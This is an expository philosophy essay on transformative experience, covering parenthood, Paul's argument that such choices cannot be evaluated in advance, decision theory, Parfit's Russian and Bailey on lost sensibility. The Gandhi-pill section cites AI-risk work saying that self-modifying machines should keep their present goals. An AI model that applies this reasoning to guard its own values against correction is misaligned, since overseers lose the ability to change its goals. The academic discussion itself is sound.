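# Transformative Experience: Judging a Change of Values from Before or After It

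## What it means for an experience to change what someone values

A transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. The usual example is becoming a parent. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term its present meaning in a 2014 book, and other writers have since applied it to migration, war, religious conversion, serious illness and falling in love. The person before the change and the person after it may disagree about whether it was good, and each judges by values the other does not hold, so it is hard to say who is the better judge of that life.

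Take a woman in her thirties who has a steady partner, enough money and no children, and who is trying to decide whether to have one. She expects to lose her evenings, and she suspects that she would lose some friends as well. Plenty of people see it her way. For Pew Research Center's *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don’t Have Children* (2024), researchers surveyed 770 Americans aged 18 to 49 who had no children and thought it unlikely that they ever would. Of these, 80% said that not having children had made it easier to find time for hobbies and interests, and 58% said the same about having an active social life. (Most of them had more or less made up their minds, so they are probably surer of the costs than she is.)

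The programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2019) had similar fears before he had children. Parents struck him as dull and harried, and when friends had a baby he congratulated them but was privately glad it was them and not him. After having children, he wrote that what he had dreaded turned out to be wonderful. He admits that he gets less work done, has to keep to the children's schedule, and misses being able to leave for another country on short notice. But he adds that he hardly ever used that freedom, and he counts more happy moments since having children than before. A parent who feels like this may well deny having lost anything important.

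A person's earlier standpoint is the values and beliefs they have before the change, and their later standpoint is those they have after it. Both terms also apply to a machine whose goals change. The parent's judgment doesn't automatically settle the matter, even though the parent has lived both ways and the childless woman only one, because becoming a parent may have shaped that judgment. Graham saw this problem in his own case and compared himself to a cult member who promises newcomers that they will be happy inside the cult, when they will be happy there because of what joining does to their minds.

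### The two parts of a transformative experience

Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) sets out a strict sense in which an experience has to change a person in two ways to count as transformative. It must be *epistemically transformative*, which means it teaches the person what something is like when they could not have learned this without having the experience. It must also be *personally transformative*, which means it changes their core preferences, their priorities or their sense of what it is like to be them.

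Tasting Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, for the first time is epistemically transformative because you can't learn how it tastes from a description, but it changes almost nobody's life. Paul (2015) borrows this example from the philosopher David Lewis in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. No two apples taste exactly alike, so if any new experience counted, tasting each apple would be epistemically transformative too. Paul therefore requires a new *kind* of experience, and sorts kinds in the ordinary, fairly coarse way.

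Personal transformation alone is harder to illustrate. Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, describes Patrick, who lives alone again after a long relationship ends. He already knows what living alone is like, but this time he grows in confidence and comes to value his independence in a way he never had. On Paul's definition, this looks like a personal change without an epistemic one. But Randell thinks Patrick does learn something, because he meets a familiar experience from a new perspective, and she would widen the definition to include his case. If she is right, purely personal cases may be rare.

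Becoming a parent usually does both. New parents learn what having their own child is like, and Paul thinks most of them also reorder their priorities around the child. Some parents get roughly what they expected, and others find that the mixture of joy and difficulty does not suit them. The philosophically difficult cases are parents who did not expect what they got, but welcomed it because parenthood had changed them.

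The change can also be gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a relationship that lasts for decades. No single coffee or dinner transforms either partner, but neither could have imagined at the start the bond they have by the end. In such a case, nobody can name the day when the earlier standpoint gave way to the later one.

### Better means, reinterpreted ends and new ends

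People say that their values have changed when quite different things have happened to them, and it matters a great deal which.

Sometimes an experience only shows a person a better way to get something they already valued. Before he had children, Graham occasionally had moments when there was nowhere else he would rather be. With children, he could have several in a day. He also realised that he had misjudged family life because he had noticed other people's children only when they were noisy. Correcting a judgement based on a bad sample changes a person's plans but not their ends. The earlier Graham would have had good reason to accept the correction, because he was mistaken by his own standards.

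A discovery can also make it unclear what one of a person's existing goals means. Suppose a farmer has always intended to leave the farm to his son, and then learns that the boy he brought up is not his biological child. He now has to work out what he meant by "son", which is different from finding a better way to get what he wanted or ceasing to want it. Asking why he wanted a son to inherit gives him some help, but his earlier standpoint may not settle the question, because he never had to distinguish between a biological son and a boy he raised as his son. Researchers who model the goals of machines study an extreme version of this problem called an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goal uses terms that its new model of the world doesn't contain.

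Other experiences replace the end itself. Driving home from the hospital with his newborn son, Graham felt protective towards every pedestrian at a crossing, because each of them was somebody's child. He also reports, with discomfort, that having children may make a person less ambitious, though ambition had always been part of his identity. Nothing in his earlier values implies that this change corrects an error. An ambitious man who learned he would soon care less about his work could reasonably regard that as a loss. Paul describes the general pattern in a footnote, where she says that someone's present preferences may give parenthood a negative value, and that having the child may then create preferences that give it a positive one. She adds that there is sociological evidence for this.

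So the later standpoint has its best claim to authority when the person's ends have stayed the same and only their information has improved. When the ends are new, a parent's greater experience does not settle the dispute, because the person judges the experience by different ends before and after it. Most real changes probably involve both new information and new ends, and the person who has changed will find it hard to tell them apart. A parent who says "I simply didn't understand" may be reporting a corrected mistake, or may be describing a new end as if they had discovered it. Graham separates the two in his own case with unusual care, but he does so as a parent, so his worry about the cult member applies to that judgment too.

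### Choosing, appraising and acting for someone else

The woman deciding whether to have a child has to choose with the knowledge and values she has now. Telling her that she will understand later does not help her much.

People who look back on a change can ask whether it was good that it happened. This is different from asking whether they chose well, because someone can be glad of an outcome and still think they chose it recklessly, and many people never chose at all. In *Expanding transformative experience*, Carel and Kidd (2019) criticise the philosophical literature for concentrating on changes that people choose and mostly enjoy, when illness, accidents, violence and forced migration transform people who had no decision to make. One of their examples is the writer Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz and later wrote that this past, taken as a whole, "has made me richer and surer". Carel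 and Kidd nevertheless describe its effect on him personally as deeply negative. Even if we accept Levi's appraisal, it would be grotesque to treat it as a reason for putting anyone through the same thing. Judging a change good afterwards is therefore not automatically a reason to choose it, and still less to impose it on someone.

Sometimes people must decide for someone whose values will change or already have. Parents of a deaf child may have to decide about a cochlear implant, a device that gives access to sound and that surgeons usually fit before the age of three. The child will grow up in either a largely hearing world or a largely deaf one, with different communities and goods, and as an adult may be unable to say what the other life would have been worth. A person with dementia may want something that conflicts with the instructions they wrote while well, and a relative or doctor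 has to decide which wishes to follow. In both cases, the person deciding has neither the earlier nor the later standpoint of the person who changes, and brings their own values to the decision.

### Utility and expected utility

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, is the standard tool for choices made before the experience. A *utility* is a number that represents how much someone values a possible outcome, and a *utility function* lists these numbers for all the outcomes. In *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) describes how an agent evaluates an option by assigning a value to each possible outcome, estimating its probability, multiplying the two and adding up the results. The total is the option's *expected utility*. The agent calculates this for every option and picks the one with the highest total.

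Here is the woman's decision with invented numbers. She thinks that if she had a child there would be a 0.3 chance of keeping her friends and a 0.7 chance of losing most of them. She gives a utility of 60 to having a child and keeping her friends, −20 to having a child and losing them, and 10 to staying childless. The expected utility of having a child is then:

(0.3 × 60) + (0.7 × −20) = 18 − 14 = 4

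Since 4 is less than 10, she should stay childless. Now suppose that parenthood would change her, so that she would give 90 and 70 to the same two outcomes, and still give 10 to childlessness:

(0.3 × 90) + (0.7 × 70) = 27 + 49 = 76

The outcomes and the probabilities are the same as before, and the advice is the opposite. (It would be a mistake to conclude that parenthood is nineteen times better for the later woman than for the earlier one. The two lists may not share a scale, so the safe comparisons are those within a single list.)

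An agent assumes fixed values when she writes down one list and uses it throughout. Marcus Arvan's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) explains why this seems natural. On the orthodox view, a rational action is the best means to whatever ends the person has, and the person's preferences define the utility function. As Villiger notes, the standard theory uses only current preferences. A woman who follows it can still take the coming change into account by treating "becoming someone who minds less about her friends" as one more feature of an outcome and asking how much she would like that today. The calculation therefore still works when values change, but she is judging every outcome by her earlier values alone, and that needs a defence the calculation cannot provide.

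Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work on "big decisions" preceded Paul's, argued that such decisions change the desires a person would use to make them, so the person has no stable utility function to decide with. Paul's argument concerns an earlier step, since she holds that a prospective parent cannot rationally assign utilities to parenthood at all.

### Why the question needs several kinds of evidence

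One suggestion is to ask people who have been through the experience. In a University of Iowa poll (2026), 52.6% of parents said they would have the same number of children if they could start again, 29.8% would have more and 6.0% would have none. In surveys in the United States and Germany, about 7–8% of parents regretted having children, according to a *Correction* (2024) to Piotrowski's *How many parents regret having children* (2021). Piotrowski found a higher share in Poland.

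A prospective parent can learn from figures like these what she will probably come to think, but not whether she ought to defer to it. Those parents all answered after having children, and if parenthood gave some of them new ends, their approval is partly a product of parenthood itself. The choice of measure also matters. Paul cites research in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average than other people, though she calls the findings mixed. Deciding whether satisfaction or willingness to do it again is the better test is already a judgment about what to value. Controlled experiments could help show what causes a change and how long it lasts, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers can rarely produce transformative experiences on demand, with psychedelic drugs as a notable exception. Whose values should count is a question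 for philosophical argument, thought experiments and decision theory. A weakness of these methods is that a philosopher can stipulate exactly what a change does to a person, but only observation can show whether real people change that way.

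## The argument that such a change cannot be evaluated in advance

In the calculation above, the woman gave a utility of 60 to having a child and keeping her friends. Paul argues that she could not justify 60 or any other number. She claims that nobody can rationally choose whether to have a first child by imagining what parenthood would be like and picking the life that seems better. The argument may not apply to someone who chooses for another reason, such as wanting an heir or more help on the farm. Paul (2015) keeps to this limit when she answers her critics in *Transformative Choice*.

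### Mary and the missing utility

The argument starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has lived since birth in a room without colour. From black-and-white books and television, she has learned everything that physics and neuroscience can teach about light and the eye. Then she leaves the room, sees something red, and learns what seeing red is like. Jackson used the case to argue that the physical facts are not all the facts. Paul sets that dispute aside and uses only the point that Mary could not have learned what seeing red is like while inside the room.

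Paul adds that because Mary doesn't know what red looks like, she doesn't know how she will react to it either. It might delight or terrify her. Even if somebody told her she would feel joy, she would not know what joy at the sight of red is like, or how strong it would be. Paul concludes that if Mary cares about what life outside would be like, she cannot put a value on leaving.

Paul thinks a childless person is in Mary's position. She has never carried, given birth to or held a child of her own, and looking after other people's children is too different to show her what having her own would be like. Part of the difference is biological, since new mothers and fathers go through hormonal changes that babysitting doesn't cause.

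The philosophers Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set the argument out in numbered premises. In simpler words:

1. Some decisions, including whether to have a first child, may lead to an experience of a kind the person has never had.
2. Before having such an experience, the person does not know what it is like.
3. Someone who does not know what an experience is like cannot rationally judge how much it would be worth to them.
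4. Someone who cannot judge what an outcome is worth cannot rationally choose between options when one of them might lead to it.
5. So nobody can make these decisions rationally.

For the woman in the example, the calculation now looks like this:

(0.3 × ?) + (0.7 × ?) = ?

The woman has nothing to compare with the 10 she gave to staying childless, so she can't rationally decide against having a child on this basis either. Paul allows ordinary people to work with rough values, but thinks the woman doesn't have even a rough value for having a child. She might correctly guess 60, but it would still be a guess.

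Paul considers two rules that decision theorists have for people who know very little. *Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and *maximax* means choosing the option whose best outcome is best. Neither rule requires probabilities, but a person still needs to know the values of the outcomes to use them. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can play safe and order the steak, because she has eaten decent steak and bad fish before. A visitor to Australia who must choose between marmalade and Vegemite has no such experience to rely on. Paul thinks that calling the possible outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" doesn't help her, because she doesn't know how intense either would be.

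A prospective parent knows some things, such as that children cost money and wake up at night, but Paul argues that the unknown part might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything known.

### The second problem: changed preferences

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, gives an example of a man who has no uncertainty left but still doesn't know what to do. He is deciding whether to adopt a child. He now values time with friends above time with family, and he knows that adopting would reverse this and would also give him more time with family and less with friends. He should not adopt according to his present utilities, but he should according to the utilities he would have as a father.

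*Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's 2014 book, illustrates the same problem. You have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it, and they love it and would never go back, but they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul's *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) gives a more extreme case. Suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is content afterwards, and that experts predict you would be too. That is plainly no reason to have one. The example shows that being content after a change is sometimes no reason to choose it, but it doesn't show that this is always so, because a lobotomy damages the capacity to judge a life and becoming a parent presumably doesn't.

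Dougherty and colleagues accept that changed preferences are a real difficulty for decision theory. But they think this difficulty is old, and separate from Mary's, since a person can face either one without the other. Paul replies that in life-defining cases the new knowledge is so profound that it brings a change of self with it. That may well be true of parenthood, but Pettigrew's example of the adopter shows that one solution still would not solve both problems.

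### Learning from people who have done it

Premise 3 has drawn most of the criticism. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet (often called a mystery box in retellings), which gives customers an experience that almost none of them had before going in. Entry is free, and thousands of people have tried it and all valued it greatly. Mary should obviously go in, although she has no idea what will happen to her there. Knowing what an experience is like is therefore different from knowing how good it is. Likewise, people who have never been tortured can rationally pay a lot to avoid it. Behaviour is also evidence of how good an experience is. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog running around on a beach, but anyone can see that the dog is enjoying it.

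The same authors point out that if premise 3 of the original argument were true, hardly any decision could be rational, because almost any decision carries some chance of a new kind of experience. If Mary accepts a first date, for example, there is a small chance that she will end up a parent. Paul has since narrowed her focus to high-stakes choices.

Paul has also partly conceded the point about testimony. In her first paper she described Anne, who has always expected that a child would make her miserable but has one anyway because the statistics favour it. Paul found this bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has simply learned something about what she will like. When they put the Mystery Closet to Paul, she agreed that Mary could rationally trust the customers, but answered that people who have been through real transformative experiences disagree widely about their value. By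 2019 she was writing that expert advice does supply the missing value, although it cannot teach what the experience is like. You can tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour, and he will still not know what green looks like. This seems right, and it means giving up premise 3 wherever the evidence is good.

The evidence about parenthood is not that good. Dougherty and colleagues compare two versions of a case about durian, a pungent Asian fruit. If half of those who try it quite like it and half feel slightly sick, Mary can give each result a probability of 0.5. More realistically, a guidebook tells her that many people consider durian a delicacy, a friend calls it the king of fruits, and her guards shrug. It is hard to derive a probability from that, but they add that it is just as hard in an example from the philosopher Adam Elga that involves no new experience.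 A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. So messy evidence makes the decision about a child difficult, but this difficulty doesn't depend on the experience being new.

The philosopher Sarah Moss defends Paul here. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of her example, half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural, the injection that numbs the lower body, do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her own chance is one half, because she can't rule out belonging to the group with the lower figure. Parenthood is harder still, because perhaps nobody has identified the traits that matter. Moss makes a good point about knowledge, but it defends Paul only if rational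 choice requires knowing one's chances. Expected utility requires only reasonable degrees of belief, and a woman who knows nothing special about herself can reasonably start from the general figure and revise it as she learns more.

### Similar experiences and better imagination

Other critics think the childless know more about parenthood than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Elizabeth Harman argues that bringing up a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, is evidence of what parenthood is like. Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar case for babysitting and even for raising a cat. Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough such experience may already know what parenthood is like, in which case a first child would not be transformative for her. This reply preserves Paul's definition but weakens the argument, because whether a first child is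 transformative now varies from person to person, and Paul can no longer draw a conclusion about prospective parents in general.

Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, accepts Paul's claim that the childless cannot know what parenthood is like, and even that the unknown part outweighs the rest. He argues that they can still predict whether the unknown part will be good or bad. What an experience feels like depends on its other features and on the person having it, and statistical regularities, which he calls linking principles, connect these to the feeling. For example, Vegemite is very salty, and "supertasters", who have more and keener taste buds than most people, tend to dislike strong flavours. A supertaster can therefore expect to dislike Vegemite without knowing what it tastes like. Similarly, children of depressed parents more often have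 emotional and behavioural disorders, and parents of children with such disorders report more stress and lower well-being. A woman with depression thus has some reason, though not a decisive one, to expect that becoming a parent now would go badly for her.

Sharadin's principles don't give the woman enough to decide. Parenthood could be good and still be worse than the childless life she would give up, so she needs some idea of how good it would be. Sharadin also says that a woman who will change can often predict how, and can then estimate how parenthood will feel to the person she is likely to become. He may be right, but this assumes that she should judge by the later person's reaction, which is what Pettigrew's adopter was unsure about.

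Other critics attribute the difficulty to the limits of imagination. Amy Kind thinks that the step from babysitting to parenthood is bigger than the step from watching children to babysitting, but of the same kind, and that a person with a strong enough imagination could get there gradually. Nomy Arpaly thinks we fail because some details don't occur to us. If a giraffe drank hot coffee, for example, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Most people have never thought of this, though they could work it out. She adds that people overrate their imagination and so dismiss testimony that would have helped them, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative.

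Paul agrees that people can train their imagination, but doubts that it will take them very far. She suggests telling a veteran that you know what it was like to fight in Vietnam because you have seen a graphic film about it. Her side of the argument is strongest where someone gains a new sense, since a person born deaf has nothing similar to build on. It is weaker for parenthood. Villiger, who surveyed the debate in 2024, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. (They may, of course, be poor at both.)

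### Probabilities for the utilities one might have

Pettigrew offers a formal repair. If a person doesn't know her own utilities, she can treat them as one more uncertain fact about the world. His example is a bet on a coin toss. Heads wins a slice of toast with Vegemite, which he has never tasted, and tails loses £1. He knows how bad losing £1 would be, but he doesn't know the value of the toast. So he splits "heads" into several finer possibilities: heads and I love Vegemite, heads and I hate it, and so on. The expected utility of an act A is then

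EU(A) = Σ p(S, uᵢ) × uᵢ(A, S)

Here S is a way the world might turn out, uᵢ is one of the utility functions he might have, and p(S, uᵢ) is the probability, if he does A, that the world is S and his utility function is uᵢ. The sum runs over every combination of S and uᵢ.

With invented numbers, say that he gives a probability of 0.5 to the toast being worth 10 to him and 0.5 to its being worth −4. Losing £1 is worth −1, and not betting is worth 0. The bet then comes to

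0.5 × [(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −4)] + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1

Since 1 is more than 0, he should take the bet. To decide this, he needed only a list of numbers and some evidence about which of them was likely to be his, so he never had to imagine the taste. For parenthood, the evidence could be a survey. If 70% of a large random sample from his own population put a high value on being a parent, he might start with a probability of 0.7 that he will too.

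This procedure also depends on having thought of the relevant possibilities. Villiger notes that Steele and Stefánsson (2022) treat Paul's problem as a case of *awareness growth*, in which a person becomes able to think of more outcomes. The childless woman can give a probability to losing her friends because she has thought of it, but she can't give one to a kind of fear or tenderness she has never thought of. She can expect some such feeling and plan for it by keeping money and time in reserve, but her table has no entry for it.

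How much this harms Pettigrew's method depends on whether other people have already had the experience. When parents say what parenthood as a whole has been worth, their answers include everything they had not foreseen, so the survey figure already covers surprises that are new only to the woman, but it cannot cover those that are new to everyone. Paul's examples of decisions with such unknowns include whether to build an artificial intelligence that surpasses humans at everything, which nobody has done before.

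### Authenticity and choosing for discovery

Paul mainly objects that a person who uses Pettigrew's method does not choose authentically. Pettigrew quotes a passage from her 2014 book in which she asks for "choosing after assessing our preferences from our first-personal point of view". She thinks someone who lets a survey of strangers set the values is like someone who follows a moral code or a social group whose values they don't share.

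Pettigrew denies that relying on the survey is like following the majority. If he learned that the parents in the survey had drastically different tastes from his in every other part of life, he would stop relying on it at once. Someone following the majority would have no reason to stop. So Pettigrew is using other people's reports to find out about himself. Dougherty and colleagues suspect that Paul confuses two meanings of "first-personal". A decision can be first-personal because it aims to satisfy one's own preferences, or because one reaches it by imagining the outcome from the inside. The first kind is plausibly connected with being true to oneself, and a survey can help a person make such a decision.

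According to Villiger, Paul's requirement was originally so strict that even someone who miraculously knew what an outcome would be worth to them, without having imagined it, would not be choosing authentically. Yet Paul allows exceptions where science can predict with very high accuracy that an experience will be good or bad, as with the long-term effects of heroin. A person may then rely on the prediction and still choose authentically. If so, it is difficult to see why weaker evidence shouldn't also count in proportion to its strength. Khan (2021), in *Rational preference in transformative experiences*, goes further and argues that Paul's definition of authenticity undermines her own argument. Paul makes imaginative acquaintance with the outcomes part of both rational and authentic preference, so it is unclear why the two should ever conflict.

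Paul later describes authentic choice more loosely, as choosing in the knowledge that the decision concerns what kind of person to become, and that one can't yet see that person clearly. This fits her own proposal, in which the woman asks whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become, rather than whether parenthood would be good for her. If she wants to find out, whether it turns out well or badly, she can rationally have a child. If she would rather stay the person she is, she can rationally decline, even if the experts are right that she would have been happier as a mother.

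One attraction of the proposal is that it spares childless people the condescension of being told that they don't know what is good for them. But a woman who has a baby to find out what it is like leaves the baby out of her reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Paul could call this a moral objection, which would apply equally to having a baby for the sake of one's own happiness. That is true, but it doesn't justify either motive. *Choosing to be changed* similarly objects that choosing for discovery alone leaves out moral reasons and the person's practical identity, meaning who she already takes herself to be.

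The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between two discoveries. Suppose the woman must choose between having a child and joining a religious order that would forbid it. Either would change her and teach her something she can't learn otherwise. As the philosopher Agnes Callard has pointed out, a bare wish to discover favours both equally. Paul answered in 2019 that such a person must choose to discover one kind of life over another. That describes her situation correctly but doesn't help her decide. She could rank the two by how good each is likely to be, but that would require the values that Paul said were missing.

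Villiger records a further objection that uses Paul's own reasoning against her. If the unknown quality of parenthood could outweigh its known drawbacks, it could also outweigh the value of discovery. Someone who finds parenthood dreadful may not be much consoled by having learned what it is like.

### The part of the argument that survives

Paul is right that some experiences teach what nothing else can, and that a person may rank the same lives differently before and after them. The rankings can conflict even if the person doesn't value outcomes by what they feel like. Pettigrew's adopter could care about his friends and family for their own sakes, with no interest in his sensations, and still face the same conflict.

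The claim that the utilities are missing does depend on the assumption that an outcome's value lies largely in what it is like to experience. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson call someone who values outcomes this way a "texture fetishist", and critics of Paul argue that most people are not like this. Rachel McKinnon considers a trans person whose life without transition is bad enough to make transition rational, even if they can't know exactly what it will be like. Paul objects to the label "texture fetishist". She points out that a woman who may have to give up part of her career to have a child wants to know what she would be getting in exchange, and that reading a picture book to a child is a different experience when the child is your own. Paul is surely right that people care what such experiences are like, and that it isn't silly to care.

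But even a texture fetishist could decide to enter the Mystery Closet because of other people's reports. Paul's argument that the utilities are missing works only for a person who cares mainly about what life will feel like and also rejects any estimate of it that she can't reach by imagining it herself. Few people would keep rejecting such estimates once someone pointed out that they were doing so. For everyone else, the utilities are uncertain, sometimes very uncertain, and probabilities can represent that.

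## Thought experiments that side with the earlier values

Pettigrew's adopter already knows how fatherhood would change his values, so better estimates would not help him decide which set of values to use. Several well-known thought experiments favour the values he has now. In one, a man tries to ensure that his current values will still bind him after he loses them.

### The Russian and his wife

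Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". By middle age he has become a cynic. He asks her to consent and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

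Normally he could release her, because someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit mentions an exception. If you make a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, begging for one doesn't release the friend, because addiction clouds your judgment. But nothing clouds the Russian's judgment, so if his wife thinks she still has to refuse, she must think she made the promise to somebody else, the young man she married. Only he could release her, and in her view he no longer exists. Parfit compares this to a case where you promise a man that you will help his children, and he then dies.

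The example draws on Parfit's view that being the same person over time depends on psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and that a person can have more or fewer of these with their past self. Parfit thinks the wife might describe her husband more accurately as two successive selves, much as historians divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. He claims only that his view makes her attitude more plausible.

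In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) thinks the example fails on Parfit's own terms. Parfit holds that a promise can bind only the self who makes it. So if the middle-aged man is another self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her own promise may no longer bind her. And the husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories and habits, so he may keep part of the young man's right to release her from it. Beck adds that she made her marriage vows to the young man, so she may now be his widow, with no power to revoke anything.

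The objection about the land is the most damaging. The wife may well owe the young man her loyalty, but her loyalty can't give him a right to somebody else's property. Readers probably also side with her because they like the idea of peasants getting land. When Parfit retold the story in 1984, he had the young man call his future self "corrupted". If a young landowner instead despised the poor, feared he would soften with age, and made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, few people would want her to keep that promise once he had softened.

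### Gandhi and the pill

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) uses a simpler case. Gandhi does not want to kill people, and someone offers him a pill that he knows would make him want to. He would probably refuse it, even though he would have no objection to killing after taking it.

The case supports a principle already built into standard decision theory: judge every act by your present values, even an act that would change them. The agent picks the act A with the highest expected utility, and u_now, the present utility function, scores every outcome:

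EU(A) = Σ p(S) × u_now(A, S)

Gandhi's later wishes are part of S, the way the world turns out. He uses them to predict what he would do, but not to score the outcome. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.9 chance that he would kill someone after taking the pill, and he assigns −1,000 to that outcome and 0 to every other. The expected value of taking the pill is then −900, and the expected value of refusing it is 0. The killer he would become might assign +50 to the same outcome, but Gandhi doesn't use that number in his calculation.

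Yudkowsky and colleagues draw a lesson about machines that can rewrite their own code. Most goals should survive the rewriting, as long as the machine correctly predicts its effects. (Other researchers have since tried to prove this for idealised machines.)

The principle does not rule out every change of values. Erratio, a LessWrong user, asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the pill, and imagines a case in which only Gandhi could kill a researcher who is about to complete a dangerous AI. Gandhi's present values may favour the pill if he cares most about how many people die, but not if he cares most about not killing anyone himself.

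Gandhi is surely right to refuse the pill in the original case. But he would learn nothing from taking it, it would give him nothing he wants, and it would endanger other people. Parenthood differs in all three ways, so his refusal is weak evidence about what a prospective parent should do.

### The claim that the person is replaced

The young Russian speaks of ceasing to exist, and philosophers who write about life-changing decisions have said similar things. In the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit wrote in *Opting* that someone facing a big decision "emerges from it a different person", because beliefs and utilities partly make people who they are. She also thought that the person could not go back, and could wish to be in the old life again only as one may wish to be a Rothschild.

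Paul thinks the change replaces the person's core preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also thinks that a childless person can imagine having a child as the person she is now, but not as the parent she would become.

None of this has to mean that anybody dies. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit says that she prefers to speak of "personality identity" rather than personal identity. The philosopher Rebecca Chan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, makes a similar distinction. The person may survive as the same individual but lose their practical identity, by which she means their core preferences, their goals and their way of dealing with the world. (Psychologists have studied which traits people regard as essential in this way, and moral character ranks high.)

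Chan uses the distinction against Pascal's Wager. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that an unbeliever should try to believe in God, because a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists. However small the probability p is, as long as it is above zero,

p × ∞ = ∞

and no finite pleasure can compete with that. The argument appeals to the unbeliever's self-interest. Chan (2019), in *Transformed By Faith*, answers that faith would turn the unbeliever into someone else in the practical sense. The infinite happiness would go to the convert, and the unbeliever who made the bet would get none of it.

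This explains why a convert's joy can fail to move an unbeliever, but it refutes the Wager only if conversion completely breaks the connection between the two. A convert normally keeps many memories and habits. If the unbeliever has even a thousandth of his usual self-concern for the convert, he should still take the bet, because a thousandth of infinite happiness is still infinite. Chan's point is stronger against finite rewards, such as a parent's contentment, because a weaker connection then reduces what the earlier person stands to gain.

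The claim that the change replaces the person can also count against the earlier standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if dementia has made a patient into a different person, holding her to her old instructions is like holding her to a stranger's. Ullmann-Margalit doesn't side with the earlier person either. She describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He had a child, became boring, and was happy. She doesn't say whether he chose right, and only asks: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" So even if replacement gives the earlier person a reason not to count the later happiness as his own, it gives him no authority over the later person.

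### What the later person may be unable to see

Bailey (2023), in *What must be lost*, argues that a change of values can take away part of what a person needs to compare their life before and after it, even though they have lived both. She focuses on a person's *sensibility*, an emotional orientation that shapes what strikes them as beautiful, funny or important. As a child, Bailey adored anything gilded and frilly, but now she loves plain, symmetrical forms and can't stand the rococo painter Fragonard.

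A change of values can distort memory, because people partly reconstruct their old feelings from what they think now. Bailey cites studies by the psychologist Levine and her colleagues, who found that the more people's view of an event had shifted, the less accurately they recalled how they had felt about it. They rarely misremembered whether the feeling was good or bad, but they misjudged how strong it was. Bailey wonders whether a homebody who turned into a party person would still remember how satisfying an early night used to be. Graham, looking back as a father, says he hardly ever used his freedom to travel. That may be so, but he could misremember how much the freedom meant to him before he became a parent.

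Bailey thinks people can lose something even when they remember their old values well. She has some memory of what it was like to admire Fragonard's *The Swing*. But when she looks at the painting now, its frilliness immediately strikes her as awful, so she can't see it as wonderful. Her old admiration no longer makes sense to her. If the painting really is wonderful, she has lost the ability to appreciate it, and she can't see for herself what she is missing. Similarly, once the childless woman is a mother, she might remember that she enjoyed her friends but no longer see why losing them was serious.

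Bailey acknowledges that people feel nostalgia, which they could hardly do if they had entirely forgotten how the old life felt, and that some people keep two sensibilities side by side. And if the old enthusiasm was an illusion, losing touch with it may be a good sign. So the fact that a parent sees no loss doesn't show whether there was one. Bailey's argument weakens the claim "I have lived both ways, so I know", but it doesn't make the earlier person a better judge of the whole, because she can't yet see what the new life has to offer.

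### Childhood ambitions and bad starting values

R. M. Hare gave the example of a young boy who wanted to be a train driver. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, cites it alongside his own example of Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band. She has completely lost that wish and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Hardly anyone would say that Hare's boy must grow up to drive trains, as he would have to if earlier values had authority just because they came first.

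The principle taken from Gandhi's case seems to avoid this problem, since the adult also judges by present values, which no longer include trains. But suppose the boy could take a pill at age eight that would fix his ambitions for life. By that principle, he should take it if he cares about trains more than anything else, yet most adults are probably glad that nobody offered them such a pill.

Pettigrew's example of Erik raises a different worry about counting only present values. For an extra £50 now, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't then. If only his present tastes count, he should pay. A defender can reply that sensible people already care about what they will enjoy later, so if Erik is sensible, his present values include a reason to keep his money. This reply doesn't work for someone who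 doesn't care about his old age at all.

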